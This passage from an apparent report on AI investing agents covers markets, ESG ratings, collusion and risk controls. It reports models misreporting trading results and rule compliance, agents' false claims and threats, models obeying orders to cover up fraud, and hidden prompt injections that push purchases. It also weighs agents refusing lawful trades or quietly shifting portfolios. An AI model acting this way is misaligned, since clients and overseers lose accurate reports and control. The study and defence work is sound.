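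Claude Opus 5, the only model that Xu and colleagues tested in this way, deceived less often when they added more inducements. It deceived in 58.7% of runs with a reward alone but in 19.3% with all four inducements, while its refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. Xu and colleagues suggest that heavy-handed manipulation triggers the model's safety training. If so, a current model might refuse in the 2023 scenario, with its failing firm and pleading colleagues, but still misreport its results under an ordinary profit target.

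An agent can also break the law through carelessness. In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had models trade for ten simulated days under rules based on those of the United States, mainland China and Hong Kong, plus one looser and one stricter set. Software checked every order and rejected 8.9% of those from GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% from Claude Fable and 18.9% from Kimi K3. Some of these orders failed for practical reasons, such as a lack of cash, but 8.0%, 11.5% and 11.8% of all the models' respective orders broke a market rule. Astra's rate was low partly because it placed no orders in 42.5% of sessions. Its rejection rate was 14.6% when it was told to act aggressively and 3.2% when it was told to be conservative.

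In an earlier run, DeepSeek V4 Pro was under a rule against trading at prices more than 10% away from the previous day's close. It noted that the price had risen 15.4% and was far outside the limit. It then ordered a sale at that price and wrote that the order complied with all the rules.

Software outside the model can stop an agent from breaching a numerical mandate, whether or not the breach is deliberate. *OpenPM* (2026), a portfolio-management test, keeps such a check even though all the models it tested stayed within their mandates. But the check cannot recognise insider trading from the order alone, because a purchase based on a tip looks like any other. A more reliable precaution is to deny the agent access to places where tips arrive, such as the client's work email.

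The evidence on harm to third parties is more worrying, though it doesn't come from investing. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes a test in which 16 models were told to protect a company's profits and ordered to help cover up fraud and violence. Twelve followed the criminal instructions in at least half of the runs. Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 resisted, which shows that a profit goal doesn't have to override everything else.

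### A simulation without a planted temptation

These experiments deliberately tempted models. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) left any temptation to arise on its own. Thirteen models ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year and could email one another. Their instructions were to run the business profitably and didn't mention honesty or deception. Of 2,583 emails, 12.6% contained false claims, manipulation, threats or attempts to coordinate prices. About two-thirds of these were false claims.

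If financial pressure makes agents dishonest, misaligned emails should be more common when revenue is falling. Li and colleagues found no such effect. The *odds ratio*, which compares the odds of a misaligned email with and without falling revenue and equals 1 if there is no difference, was 0.85, with a 95% interval from 0.28 to 2.45. Starting from the average rate of 12.6%, this interval covers rates from about 4% to 26%. The result contradicts the idea that pressure always has a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a doubling of the rate. Three days of falling revenue is also much milder pressure than the threat of closure.

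Misaligned emails were more likely when the sender was short of stock (odds ratio 1.58) and when the other agent had recently sent a misaligned email (odds ratio 1.65). The association with low stock was weaker when other models classified the emails.

Many of the false claims look like carelessness. Li and colleagues had summaries of the model's reasoning for 218 misaligned emails. Only 33 of these showed clear intent, and none of the 33 was a false factual claim. The agents could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against their own bank records. An investor can therefore catch both lies and careless mistakes by comparing the agent's report with the broker's records.

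Agents' honesty also depends on the penalty for lying. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o agents sell goods whose quality buyers couldn't see in advance. The sellers overstated quality when buyers' ratings were the only check on them, and did so less when they could lose a deposit for a false claim.

### What simulated scenarios can establish

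A simulation can prove that a behaviour is possible, as the 2023 experiment did for insider trading. Paired tests like DECEPEVAL are also good evidence about causes, because the two versions of a task differ in only one respect. But simulations can't show how often agents misbehave in real accounts, because that also depends on how often they have an incentive to do so.

Suppose a model trades on 35% of the tips it receives, and one account in 10,000 receives a tip each year. The 70,000 agent accounts at Robinhood would then make two or three illegal trades a year. If one account in 100 received a tip, they would make about 245 such trades. Nobody seems to have measured how often agents come across inside information. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, so the measured rates may be too low.

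### From values to instructions

The simplest way to give an agent ethical standards is an *exclusion list* of companies or industries it must not buy. Ordinary software can enforce the list as a hard limit, but someone has to decide which companies belong on it. An aircraft maker that earns 30% of its revenue from fighter jets counts as a weapons maker if the threshold is 5% but not if it is 50%. The software also has to check what each fund holds and update the list when companies merge.

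Clients with broader concerns often rely on *ESG ratings*, which score companies on environmental, social and governance performance. Rating agencies disagree a lot. MIT Sloan reported an average correlation of 0.61 between five agencies' ratings. At that correlation, if the scores follow bell curves, about 29% of the companies in one agency's better half fall in another's worse half.

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) traces the disagreement among six ESG rating agencies to three sources. *Scope* is the choice of which issues to include, such as lobbying. *Measurement* is how an agency assesses an issue, such as judging labour practices by lawsuits or by staff turnover. *Weight* is how much each issue counts. The paper attributes 56% of the disagreement to measurement, 38% to scope and only 6% to weight. Knowing that a client cares more about pollution than about corporate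 governance therefore resolves little of the disagreement, because the agencies also disagree about which companies pollute.

ESG ratings will probably continue to differ because, as Berg (2025) points out, they have no single measurable outcome to test them against, unlike credit ratings. In *Toward Trustworthy Evaluation of Sustainability Rating Methodologies*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) find that ratings of the same company still vary widely. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) find useful information in the ratings but oppose standardising them, partly because companies could learn to manipulate a fixed measure. An agent that maximises its portfolio's ESG score would have the same problem as one that maximises its Sharpe ratio.

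An agent could instead read companies' reports and judge them itself, but models disagree too. *Limited Marginal Benefit of Reasoning-Heavy LLM Deployment in ESG Narrative Scoring* (2026) compared four models that scored Japanese companies from 1 to 5. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The version in this test counts near misses as partial agreement. Kappa was 0.65 for whether a company follows outside standards, 0.36 for how specific its targets are, and 0.30 for how well it tracks its progress. The models agreed more on how to rank the companies, with an average rank correlation of 0.71. *TRAE* (2026) reports that models also disagree about which passages are relevant to ESG.

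"Avoid the worst fifth of each industry" is therefore a more reliable instruction than "avoid any company that scores below 3". But it doesn't suit a client who objects to a whole industry, such as tobacco, because the agent could still buy the industry's better-scoring companies.

Instead of avoiding a company, a client can keep its shares and vote at its annual meeting. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) argue in *Exit versus Voice* that voting usually achieves more than selling if most shareholders care at least a little about the harm a company does, because someone else buys the shares that an objector sells. Someone who directly owns shares in 500 companies may face several thousand votes a year, far more than most people would read about. An agent could cast these votes, but it would need to know the client's views on many subjects. It also can't vote at companies on the client's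 exclusion list, so the client has to choose between avoiding weapons makers and trying to change them.

### Sustainability preferences in EU law

Since 2022, firms in the EU that assess suitability have had to ask clients about their sustainability preferences. Linklaters, a law firm, reports that ESMA reviewed how 245 firms do this and published the results in May 2026.

The questions will probably change, because EU negotiators agreed on 19 November 2026 to revise the Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation (SFDR), according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement to simplify transparency rules for sustainable financial products* (2026). Anadolu Ajansı's *AB, finansal ürünlerde sürdürülebilirlik kurallarını sadeleştirecek* describes three new product categories, which are sustainable, in transition to sustainability, and basic ESG. At least 70% of a product's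 investments must fit its strategy, and the product must exclude harmful industries and activities. Haberler's *AB, finansal ürünler için üç sürdürülebilirlik kategorisinde anlaştı* (2026) reports that the rules take effect two years after official publication, which means late 2028 at the earliest.

The consultancy Projective Group explains that the proposed revision removes the definition of "sustainable investment" that the current client questions depend on, but sees no sign that the duty to ask those questions will disappear. Chambers, a legal publisher, expects later rules to match clients' preferences to the new categories.

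An agent could use the categories as a first filter, but it would still need to ask what the client objects to. Before the deal, Eurosif (2026), an association for sustainable finance, criticised both sides' drafts for lacking criteria for products with social aims. The categories may therefore be of little help to a client who cares mainly about working conditions. They also cover products such as funds, not the individual shares an agent might buy. EBF (2026), the European banks' federation, asked lawmakers to apply the rules on client preferences to all financial instruments.

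### The model's own ethical leanings

An agent may not be neutral about ethics even if its client says nothing about them. Li and Yu (2026), in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, gave ten models two surveys designed for human investors and collected 100 answers to each question from every model. US retail investors had expected annual returns over ten years of 7.13% from the stock market and 5.20% from ESG portfolios. The models' forecasts were 6.80% and 6.60%. On a $20,000 investment, choosing ESG would cost about $6,600 over ten years by the investors' figures and about $700 by the models'.

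A third of fund managers refused to accept any loss of return for environmental or social benefits, but none of the models refused. The models' answers also varied much less than people's. The models chose "it is the right thing to do" 61% of the time when asked for a reason to invest in ESG.

These are survey answers, and a model may act differently when it trades. But Li and Yu studied more than 36,000 reports by stock analysts and found that analysts became more positive about companies with high ESG scores after they started using language models. Ouyang and colleagues found that ethical training also made models more averse to risk, which can affect the portfolio too.

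A model may guess a client's values from their background. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) warns that religious framing in AI financial advice can lead to recommendations that don't match the client's values. Clients should therefore tell the agent whether they want only returns or want to exclude certain companies, such as weapons makers.

### Lawful trades and the agent's duty to obey

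Some people think an agent should carry out any legal order. They argue that investors may do anything lawful with their own money, and that giving the order to an agent doesn't change what the investor is doing. In their view, an agent that refuses takes away the investor's freedom and imposes its developer's values.

In his 1970 essay *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*, Milton Friedman argued that a company's managers work for its owners, who generally want as much profit as possible within the law and "ethical custom". In his view, a manager who gives up profit for a social cause is spending other people's money, and owners who support the cause can donate to it themselves. An agent that favours companies with high ESG scores without telling the investor does what Friedman objected to.

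Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, accept that managers should serve the owners but deny that owners want only money. They also point out that donating money to repair harm is a poor substitute for preventing it when prevention is cheaper. If a factory saves $1 million by polluting a river that costs $5 million to clean, owners who want a clean river do better by giving up the $1 million than by paying for the cleanup. Hart and Zingales therefore propose that shareholders vote on such questions.

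Friedman's position and that of Hart and Zingales differ less when an agent has one client than when a company has many owners. If the client excludes weapons makers, an agent that obeys is spending only that client's money, so Friedman has no reason to object, and Hart and Zingales would count the exclusion as part of the client's welfare. Neither position supports replacing the client's values with the model's.

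The case for obedience is weakest where it relies on the law. Laws permit some serious harms, and regulators can take years to ban a new tactic. An agent could find a harmful strategy that no lawmaker has considered. Defenders of obedience can reply that people disagree about which lawful trades are wrong, and that a legislature has a better claim than a software company to decide. This is a good reply for weapons or tobacco, which legislatures have debated for decades, but not for a tactic that nobody has debated.

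Using an agent probably also makes a difference. A person who places an order themselves has time to feel ashamed of it, and a human broker can decline to help. An agent can place the same order in thousands of accounts within seconds. On the other hand, if a few companies' models serve most investors and all of them refuse a trade, the refusal works almost like a ban that no legislature passed. A short, published list of trades that agents refuse because they would seriously harm others would limit both dangers.

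Developers make an ethical choice whether they build an agent to obey every lawful order or to refuse some. It matters more whether the client can see what the agent is doing. The client can place an order by hand if the agent openly refuses it, but won't know to correct a portfolio that the agent has shifted without saying so.

Even if the argument succeeds, it justifies only trades the client has ordered. The nurse may lawfully buy shares in the drug company, but that isn't evidence that she wants to. When an agent comes up with a trade itself, it needs some reason to think the client would approve. It could ask her at the start about a few contrasting examples, such as a cigarette maker, a payday lender and a company that raises the price of an essential drug. It could then ask again before buying anything similar to the ones she rejected.

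## What happens when many agents follow similar goals

A market full of investing agents can be unsafe even if every agent understands its investor, keeps to its limits and obeys the law. Safety also depends on three conditions across the market. The agents' orders have to be too small to move the price, which is true of one account but not of a million that sell together. Their trades have to be largely independent, so that when one agent sells, another is often buying. When most agents want to sell, someone else has to buy at close to the last price. No agent can check these conditions from inside one account.

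### A million accounts with the same target

Suppose a million investors each have $10,000 and tell their agents to keep the portfolio's volatility at 10%. If the agents hold only stocks and cash, a portfolio's volatility is its share in stocks multiplied by the market's volatility σ, so the right share is 10/σ, with σ in percent. That is 67% when market volatility is 15% and 33% when it is 30%. If volatility jumps from 15% to 30%, each agent follows its instructions by selling about $3,300 of stocks, and together they sell about $3.3 billion.

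The sales can then raise volatility again. Suppose, for illustration, that each $1 billion of sales raises volatility by 2 percentage points. The first $3.3 billion raises it to 37%, so the agents cut stocks to 27% and sell another $0.6 billion. Each round is smaller than the last, and volatility settles at 38% after about $4 billion of sales in total. With ten million accounts, it would settle at 150%, after the agents had sold $60 billion of the $67 billion they held in stocks.

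Nothing on this scale exists yet. In October 2026, Robinhood's agent accounts held about a fortieth of the $10 billion in the example. US shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars change hands on a normal day, so sales of $3.3 billion spread over a week would hardly matter. They could matter a lot if the agents all checked volatility on the same timer and sold within a few minutes, or if they were selling something that few people trade.

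The volatility-scaled rewards that Aldridge and colleagues describe also make an agent reduce its exposure when volatility rises, even if the investor hasn't asked for a volatility target. Xia and colleagues consider it plausible that similar agents would also hit their stop-losses (preset prices at which they sell) at the same moment.

In the flash crash of May 2010, simple algorithms with similar rules of thumb together briefly erased nearly $1 trillion of market value, according to *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026).

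### Herding, common errors and tacit collusion

Agents can harm a market together in several ways, which call for different remedies:

| | What the agents do | Who gains | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herding | Sell because others are selling, or react to the same trigger | Usually nobody in the herd | Different goals, triggers and timing |
| Common model error | Misread the same information in the same way | Traders who spot the mistake | Different models and sources |
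| Tacit collusion | Compete less than they could, without any agreement | The colluding agents | More competitors |

Strictly speaking, herding means ignoring one's own information to follow others. The volatility example is herding only in a looser sense, because the agents react to volatility and not to one another. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, cites Federal Reserve experiments in which language-model agents herded less than human subjects and relied mostly on their own information. This is reassuring about imitation but not about shared errors, because agents that ignore one another will still sell together if they read the same article with the same model.

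### How alike language models trade

Ross, So and colleagues gave seven models 64 market scenarios that differed in the gap between a share's price and its fair value, along with recent price moves, volatility and analysts' views. They subtracted the part of each model's trades that the price gap explained, then measured how closely the remainders moved together in each of the 21 pairs of models.

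If *N* models have remainders with variance *s*² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)*s*²/*N* + ρ*s*²

Adding models shrinks (1 − ρ)*s*²/*N* towards zero but leaves ρ*s*² unchanged. In the experiment, *s*² was 0.021 and ρ*s*² was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of such models would cancel out only about as much noise as two independent ones.

The correlation was higher between more capable models. Sharing a provider made no measurable difference, which suggests that spreading accounts over several AI companies may not make trading much more varied. But the evidence for this is thin, because each model appears in six pairs, so the 21 results are not independent, and at most four pairs can have shared a provider. The remainders also include sensible reactions to analysts' views and price trends. Capable models may be more alike partly because they react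 to this information more consistently than weaker models do.

The experiment compared different models, whereas thousands of accounts may run the same one. Copies of one model don't always agree, but Claude Fable 5 was more consistent in Barton and colleagues' test, which suggests that copies of stronger models will agree more often.

Other studies also find strong similarity. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites work in which eight language models' share-price predictions moved together, and in which ten forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. By the formula above, that implies an average correlation of about 0.68. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a simulated market in which similar prompts produced correlated trading. Shared sources may also make agents more alike. In Ross and Lo's test, models gave different clients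 more similar portfolios when they had to search the web.

None of the studies in that survey applies existing measures of herding in real markets to live trading by agents. The evidence shows that models tend to reach similar conclusions, but not how much this has affected real prices.

### A simulated market with false news

Similar trading isn't harmful in itself. Ross, So and colleagues simulated a market in one share whose true value started at $100, jumped to $120 and later fell to $90. Language-model traders, who saw a noisy estimate of the value, traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. The price followed the value more closely when there were more language-model traders. With no noise traders left, the average gap between price and value was $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

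The researchers then showed every trader eight comments per round, all claiming the estimate was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the average gap grew to five to seven times the gap with noise traders alone. 42% of Sonnet's orders pushed the price towards the true value, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

This is a harsh test for two reasons. The comments included an instruction to trade on the lower value, so the result partly measures obedience. The test also had no better-informed traders, who in a real market would profit from buying the underpriced share and so shrink the error. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) makes the more general point that naive traders can produce good prices as long as their errors are independent, which may not be true of agents that share a model or training data.

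Someone may also have a reason to supply the false news. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a simulation in which a trading algorithm controlled a language model's posts on a social feed. The algorithm learned to mislead a trader that based its trades on the feed's sentiment, and raised its own profit by about 50%.

### Traders that learn not to compete

Tacit collusion can arise even when every agent interprets the news correctly. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $12 more than its price, and each share they buy raises the price by $1. If they compete, each buys four shares, the price rises by $8, and each makes 4 × $4 = $16. If each buys only three, the price rises by $6 and each makes 3 × $6 = $18. But a trader who buys four while the other buys three makes 4 × $5 = $20, so holding back is hard to sustain without an agreement.

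Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, showed that algorithms can learn to hold back without agreeing or communicating. They used *Q-learning*, a simple kind of reinforcement learning, in which each trader keeps a table of how valuable every order size seems in every situation. After each trade, it updates one entry:

new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × value of the best next action)

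At first the traders often choose at random, but over time they increasingly choose the option with the highest estimate. In the main experiments, two such traders knew the asset's true value and traded against people who bought and sold at random and investors who responded only to the price.

Collusion arose in two ways. In one, there was little random trading and many investors responded only to the price, so the last price showed whether both trading algorithms had kept their orders small. The algorithms learned to place small orders after a moderate price move and large ones after a big move. When the researchers forced one algorithm to buy too much for a single round, both traded aggressively in the next round and lost money, then returned to small orders. When the researchers removed the last price from the algorithms' inputs, the extra profits disappeared.

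When random trading was heavy, prices revealed too little for this to work, but the traders still held back because of a flaw in how they learned. If a large order happened to coincide with random orders in the same direction, it lost a lot of money. The algorithm then gave that order size a low value and stopped trying it, so the estimate stayed too low even though the loss was bad luck. After a lucky large order, the algorithm repeated the trade until the estimate fell to a realistic level. Large orders therefore ended up undervalued, and each trader benefited from the other's caution. The same thing happened whenever few investors responded only to the price, even if there was little random trading. Dou and colleagues call this route "artificial stupidity" and the one that relies on past prices "artificial intelligence".

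With little random trading, the two traders got about three quarters of the way from competition to a perfect cartel, which raised their profits by about 10%. The gain is small because even a perfect cartel of two would earn only 12.5% more, as in the example. Collusion also hurts others by making prices less accurate. In the example, it moves the price $6 towards the true value instead of $8. Dou and colleagues suggest that the losing investors resemble retail investors who trade on price patterns.

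### How far the collusion result reaches

Training took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. At one trade a second during US market hours, that would take between three and 8,500 years. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, doubted that anyone trains trading algorithms for so long and noted that market conditions vary widely over such periods. Dou and colleagues partly answer this objection by noting that hedge funds often train algorithms in simulated markets before using them in real ones. The simulation would still have to resemble the real market and the other traders in it.

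Another objection is to the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement. This matters legally because competition authorities usually look for communication or intent, but the people on the other side of the trades lose the same amount whether or not it is called collusion. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that the learning flaw would not count as collusion under some definitions.

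It is also unclear whether the threat of retaliation sustains the profits. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) examined 1,024 pairs of Q-learning algorithms that set the prices of goods, and found none of the signs of deterrence it tested for. Prices stayed high because the algorithms had stopped experimenting and never learned that a lower price would earn them more. The retaliation explanation has better support in the trading result, where the profits depended on the traders remembering the last price. But this shows only that the traders need the memory, not that the prospect of retaliation restrains them.

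Competition and variety among agents both seem to reduce collusion, though researchers disagree about how much. In Dou and colleagues' simulations, collusion weakened as the number of traders approached nine. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) describes one model in which five competitors are enough to restore competitive prices and others in which more competitors don't necessarily do so. In a pricing experiment in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), sustained collusion did not emerge between a language model and a Q-learning algorithm.

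Language-model agents may behave differently from Q-learning agents. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) reports that some small language models learned in training to respond to a rival's price cuts, which could sustain collusion between copies of the same model. It also warns that market outcomes alone can neither prove nor rule out collusion. A household's agent with a few thousand dollars has little to gain from limiting its trades, because its orders barely move the price of a widely traded share. Its owner is more likely to trade against a large firm's colluding algorithms than to profit from collusion.

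### The variables in Gong's market model

Gong's model of a market with many agents describes each participant by five numbers between 0 and 1. They measure autonomy, the diversity of models and data, *coupling* (the extent to which agents react to the same signals at the same speed), *concentration* (dependence on the same AI, cloud or data companies) and how well supervisors can see and reconstruct the agents' decisions.

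The model centers on the average correlation between the trades participants actually make. This correlation rises with coupling and concentration and falls with diversity. In the volatility example, having the agents check the market at different times would reduce coupling, even if they kept the same target and model. Autonomy matters because a recommendation has no effect on the price until someone carries it out. Gong expects systemic risk to grow more than proportionally when autonomy and concentration increase faster than supervisors' ability to see and intervene.

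Gong does not solve the model or estimate the strength of these effects, so it is a framework rather than a forecast. The paper's data cover how company share prices react to news about AI agents, not how agents trade. The variables are still a useful checklist, but some are hard to measure. For example, a supervisor who counted AI providers could overestimate diversity if Ross, So and colleagues are right that capable models from different companies trade alike.

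### What financial authorities have said

Official bodies mostly describe joint behaviour by agents as something to prepare for. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* warned that risks from AI were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", and asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets. In April, its deputy governor Sarah Breeden rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was waiting to see what happened. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank's tests would focus on herding that could amplify sell-offs. By June the Bank was also researching "kill switches" for trading agents, according to the OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026), though a switch that stopped every agent at once would also stop those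 that were buying.

In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), a body of regulators and central banks from the major economies, listed market correlations as one of six areas to monitor, according to A-Team Insight. In June 2026 it urged company boards to consider safeguards against risks from AI, including AI agents. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) lists the existing uses of agents in finance as fraud detection, customer service and back-office work, which suggests that trading was not yet the main concern. The FSB has since settled on 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that adopt AI.

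In a letter published in August, the FSB's chair warned that borrowing, high share prices and optimism about AI could make a market fall worse (FSB, 2026). This is a different danger from agents selling together, but the two could combine, because investors who have borrowed may have to sell on the same days as the agents.

### Whether varied agents would steady the market

Agents could also make markets calmer. An agent has no fear of its own, can trade at any hour and can buy when people are too frightened to. The simulated market without false news and the experiments in which agents herded less than people both support this. Yang cites his own earlier work, in which Q-learning speculators attacked a currency less often, and so set off fewer crises, because they were cautious about risky choices. The same caution produced collusion in noisy markets.

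But agents don't reliably stay calm. The ones in Wang's backtest sold most of their stocks during the 2020 crash. Simulated markets with language-model investors have also produced bubbles. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a simulation with up to 1,000 agents in which optimistic beliefs spread until they became self-fulfilling.

The investors' instructions may matter as much as the model. The savings account described earlier holds $8,000 in stocks and $12,000 in government debt. If stocks fall by 20%, the account is worth $18,400, of which $6,400 is in stocks. An agent told to keep 40% in stocks now buys $960 more. An agent told never to lose more than a fifth of the original $20,000 can lose only another $2,400. If it still plans for stocks to halve, it can hold at most $4,800 of them, so it sells $1,600. Five accounts with the fixed mix would be needed to absorb the sales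 of three with the loss limit.

A broker could add up such instructions and estimate how much its customers' agents would sell after a 20% fall. It can't do the same for other brokers' customers, so a supervisor would have to combine the brokers' figures. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that records how agents at different firms coordinate in a live market.

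## Limits on an agent's authority and who answers for its losses

A broker that can add up its customers' orders can also refuse one. Whether it should have refused an order, and who pays for any loss if it didn't, depends partly on the difference between what an agent can do, what the investor told it to do, and what it has legal authority to do.

Suppose an investor connects an outside agent to a $20,000 brokerage account and tells it to keep at most 40% in stocks. That instruction allows $8,000 of stocks, but the broker's software lets the agent buy $20,000, so only the agent enforces the investor's limit. The agent's legal authority comes from the investor's contract with the broker, and it is also broader than the instruction. At Robinhood, for example, customers who open an account for agents authorise them in general terms to execute trades on their behalf. If the agent misreads its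 balance and buys $18,000 of stocks, it disobeys the investor, but the broker has still received a valid order.

### The $250,000 tip

On 20 February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, announced an agent called Lobstar Wilde. He had given it a crypto wallet with $50,000 and told it to make no mistakes. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, strangers soon created a cryptocurrency named after the agent and gave its wallet 5% of the supply. The agent began sending small amounts of this token to people who asked for help. Two days after the announcement, a user on X asked for 4 SOL, worth a little over $300, to treat his uncle's tetanus. The agent tried to send him about that much in the token but sent its whole holding of more than 50 million tokens.

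*AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) reports that the agent sent about 1,000 times as many tokens as intended. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reports that the agent valued them at about $250,000, while SolanaFloor puts them at $441,000. Both figures multiply the number of tokens by a market price, but the recipient got only about $40,000 when he sold them all within fifteen minutes, probably because there were too few buyers.

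Pash later explained that the agent's software had crashed because a tool's name was too long. After the restart, the agent could still see from its notes on disk that it bought tokens and gave them away, but it had lost the conversation that recorded how many it already owned. It bought a small amount, checked its balance, mistook all 52 million tokens for the new purchase and sent them.

The instruction to make no mistakes didn't help, because the agent didn't detect its mistake. A cap of $500 per transfer, enforced by the wallet's software, would have stopped the payment. Code that subtracted the old balance from the new one would have prevented the mistake itself. Pash had focused on the agent's personality and motives, and advised other developers not to tell agents what not to do.

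A trading agent at a broker usually can't give shares to a stranger, but it could make the same mistake. If it buys five shares of a fund, finds 205 in the account and later sells them all as "the purchase", it sells 200 shares that the investor meant to keep. Miczulski cites a December 2025 study that found the opposite error, in which an agent treated a position it had already sold as still held and based further decisions on it.

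### What each control catches

| Control | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Separately funded account | Losses beyond the deposit | Loss of the whole deposit |
| Cap on order size | One huge order | Many small orders that add up |
| List of permitted assets | Options or obscure tokens | Too much of a permitted asset |
| Hard limit on each asset's share | Gradual build-up through purchases | Price moves after the purchase |
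| Order preview | A wrong share or quantity, if the investor notices | Trades that the agent should have proposed but didn't |
| Human approval | Trades the investor recognises as wrong | Mistakes the investor approves out of habit |
| Log | Nothing in advance, but it helps to explain a loss | Anything the software didn't record |
| Disconnection | Further orders | Positions the agent has already opened |
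| Filter for hostile text | Hidden instructions | Plausible false news |

These controls work best together. With a cap of $500 per order, an agent can still put the whole $20,000 into one company's shares through 40 orders, so the investor also needs a limit on the total. The cap must also count any obligation an order creates. An agent might sell a put option for $300, well within the cap, and take on an obligation to buy 100 shares at $180 each, or $18,000.

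A hard limit can control the agent's orders but not market prices. Suppose a rule sells everything once an all-stock account has fallen 20%. If stocks close 18% below their peak and open the next morning 27% below it, the rule sells at a loss of about 27%. Capping stocks at 40% of the account protects the investor better because the cap applies before the fall.

Disconnecting an agent also does not close the positions it has opened. An investor who disconnects an agent that has sold put options is still liable for any losses on those options in a crash, and the agent no longer monitors them. Robinhood warns that AI-driven strategies may be difficult to stop in real time.

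A log should record what the agent sent to the broker, since a model's own description of its trades can be wrong. EFR's *Security Risks in Agentic AI for Finance* (2026), a paper by a group of European banks and insurers, recommends storing the details and result of every tool call in records that reveal tampering. Robinhood's support staff can compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did, which helps settle disputes but doesn't stop a trade.

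### Why a rule in a prompt is weaker

A language model receives a written rule as text alongside prices, news and its stored notes, and nothing guarantees that the rule will outweigh the rest when the model produces its next step. The model can also miscalculate, as in LIVEMACE, where agents followed every hard rule in only 61–89% of rounds. A crash can even remove a rule from the input, just as one erased Lobstar Wilde's knowledge of its balance. A hard limit avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on what the model reads or calculates.

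The difference matters most when someone tries to manipulate the agent. In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. For example, a web page about a tiny company might contain invisible instructions for AI systems to buy its shares. A model cannot always distinguish its owner's instructions from those in a document, so it may follow the attacker's.

EFR recommends removing hidden text and suspicious phrases from a document before a model reads it, and checking actions against fixed rules before they happen. It warns against relying on the model's reasoning alone. In its example, an attacker persuades a bank's customer-service agent to send a large "refund" to an outside account. The rules block any refund that goes to a new account or exceeds a set amount, regardless of the agent's reasoning. An investor's list of permitted assets would likewise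 block the purchase of the tiny company's shares, however persuasive the web page was.

The list would not protect an agent from false news about a permitted company. In the study Miczulski cites, researchers fed agents fabricated news and corrupted price data, and the agents concentrated their money in fewer positions, traded more and had severe drawdowns.

Separate accounts protect a customer's money better than their information. An agent at Robinhood can still read the customer's other accounts, including account numbers and order history, according to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), an article by lawyers at Husch Blackwell. An attacker could therefore try to make the agent reveal this information even if the agent can trade with only $500.

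Hard limits can fail too. They work only if someone chooses sensible numbers, applies them to every tool that can spend money, and prevents the agent from changing them. A limit on share orders, for example, doesn't restrict payments the same agent can make through another connection.

### When approval becomes a habit

Approving every order takes time, though human approval seems the safest control because a person can spot problems that no programmer foresaw. Suppose an agent proposes ten trades a day, each takes two minutes to check, and one in 200 contains a mistake that would cost $30. The investor spends almost seven hours checking for each mistake caught, which saves about $4.50 an hour. The investor might reasonably stop reading carefully, but would then also miss the rare mistake that costs $10,000.

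Nobody seems to have measured how often investors approve an agent's trades without reading them. A similar problem occurs in hospitals, where doctors override most drug-safety warnings from prescribing software, partly because so many are irrelevant.

The software should therefore ask for approval only when a trade is unusual. It could ask when a day's purchases exceed $1,000, when the agent wants to buy something new, or when a trade would move the share of the portfolio in stocks by more than five percentage points. If this happens twice a month, the investor will have time to read each request properly. Code outside the model should apply the test to daily totals, because an agent could otherwise avoid it by splitting a $5,000 order into ten small ones. The request should come from the broker and show the amount in dollars, because an investor could easily miss what was wrong with a transfer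 of "52,000,000 tokens".

### Who bears the loss under the contracts

All five large US platforms put investment losses on the customer. The table draws on Finder's comparison of their disclosures and, for Webull, on Miczulski:

| Platform | The customer's responsibility | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood, outside agents | Bears all risk of the agent's trades and must monitor them | Separate account, notifications, disconnection |
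| Public | Decides whether a strategy is suitable and checks the instructions | Approval before an agent starts |
| SoFi's Composer | Makes the final decision on every trade | Rules set in advance, backtests |
| Coinbase for Agents | Takes full responsibility for trading activity | Separate sub-account, caps, permitted assets |
| Webull | Checks all order details before execution and monitors positions | Read-only mode |

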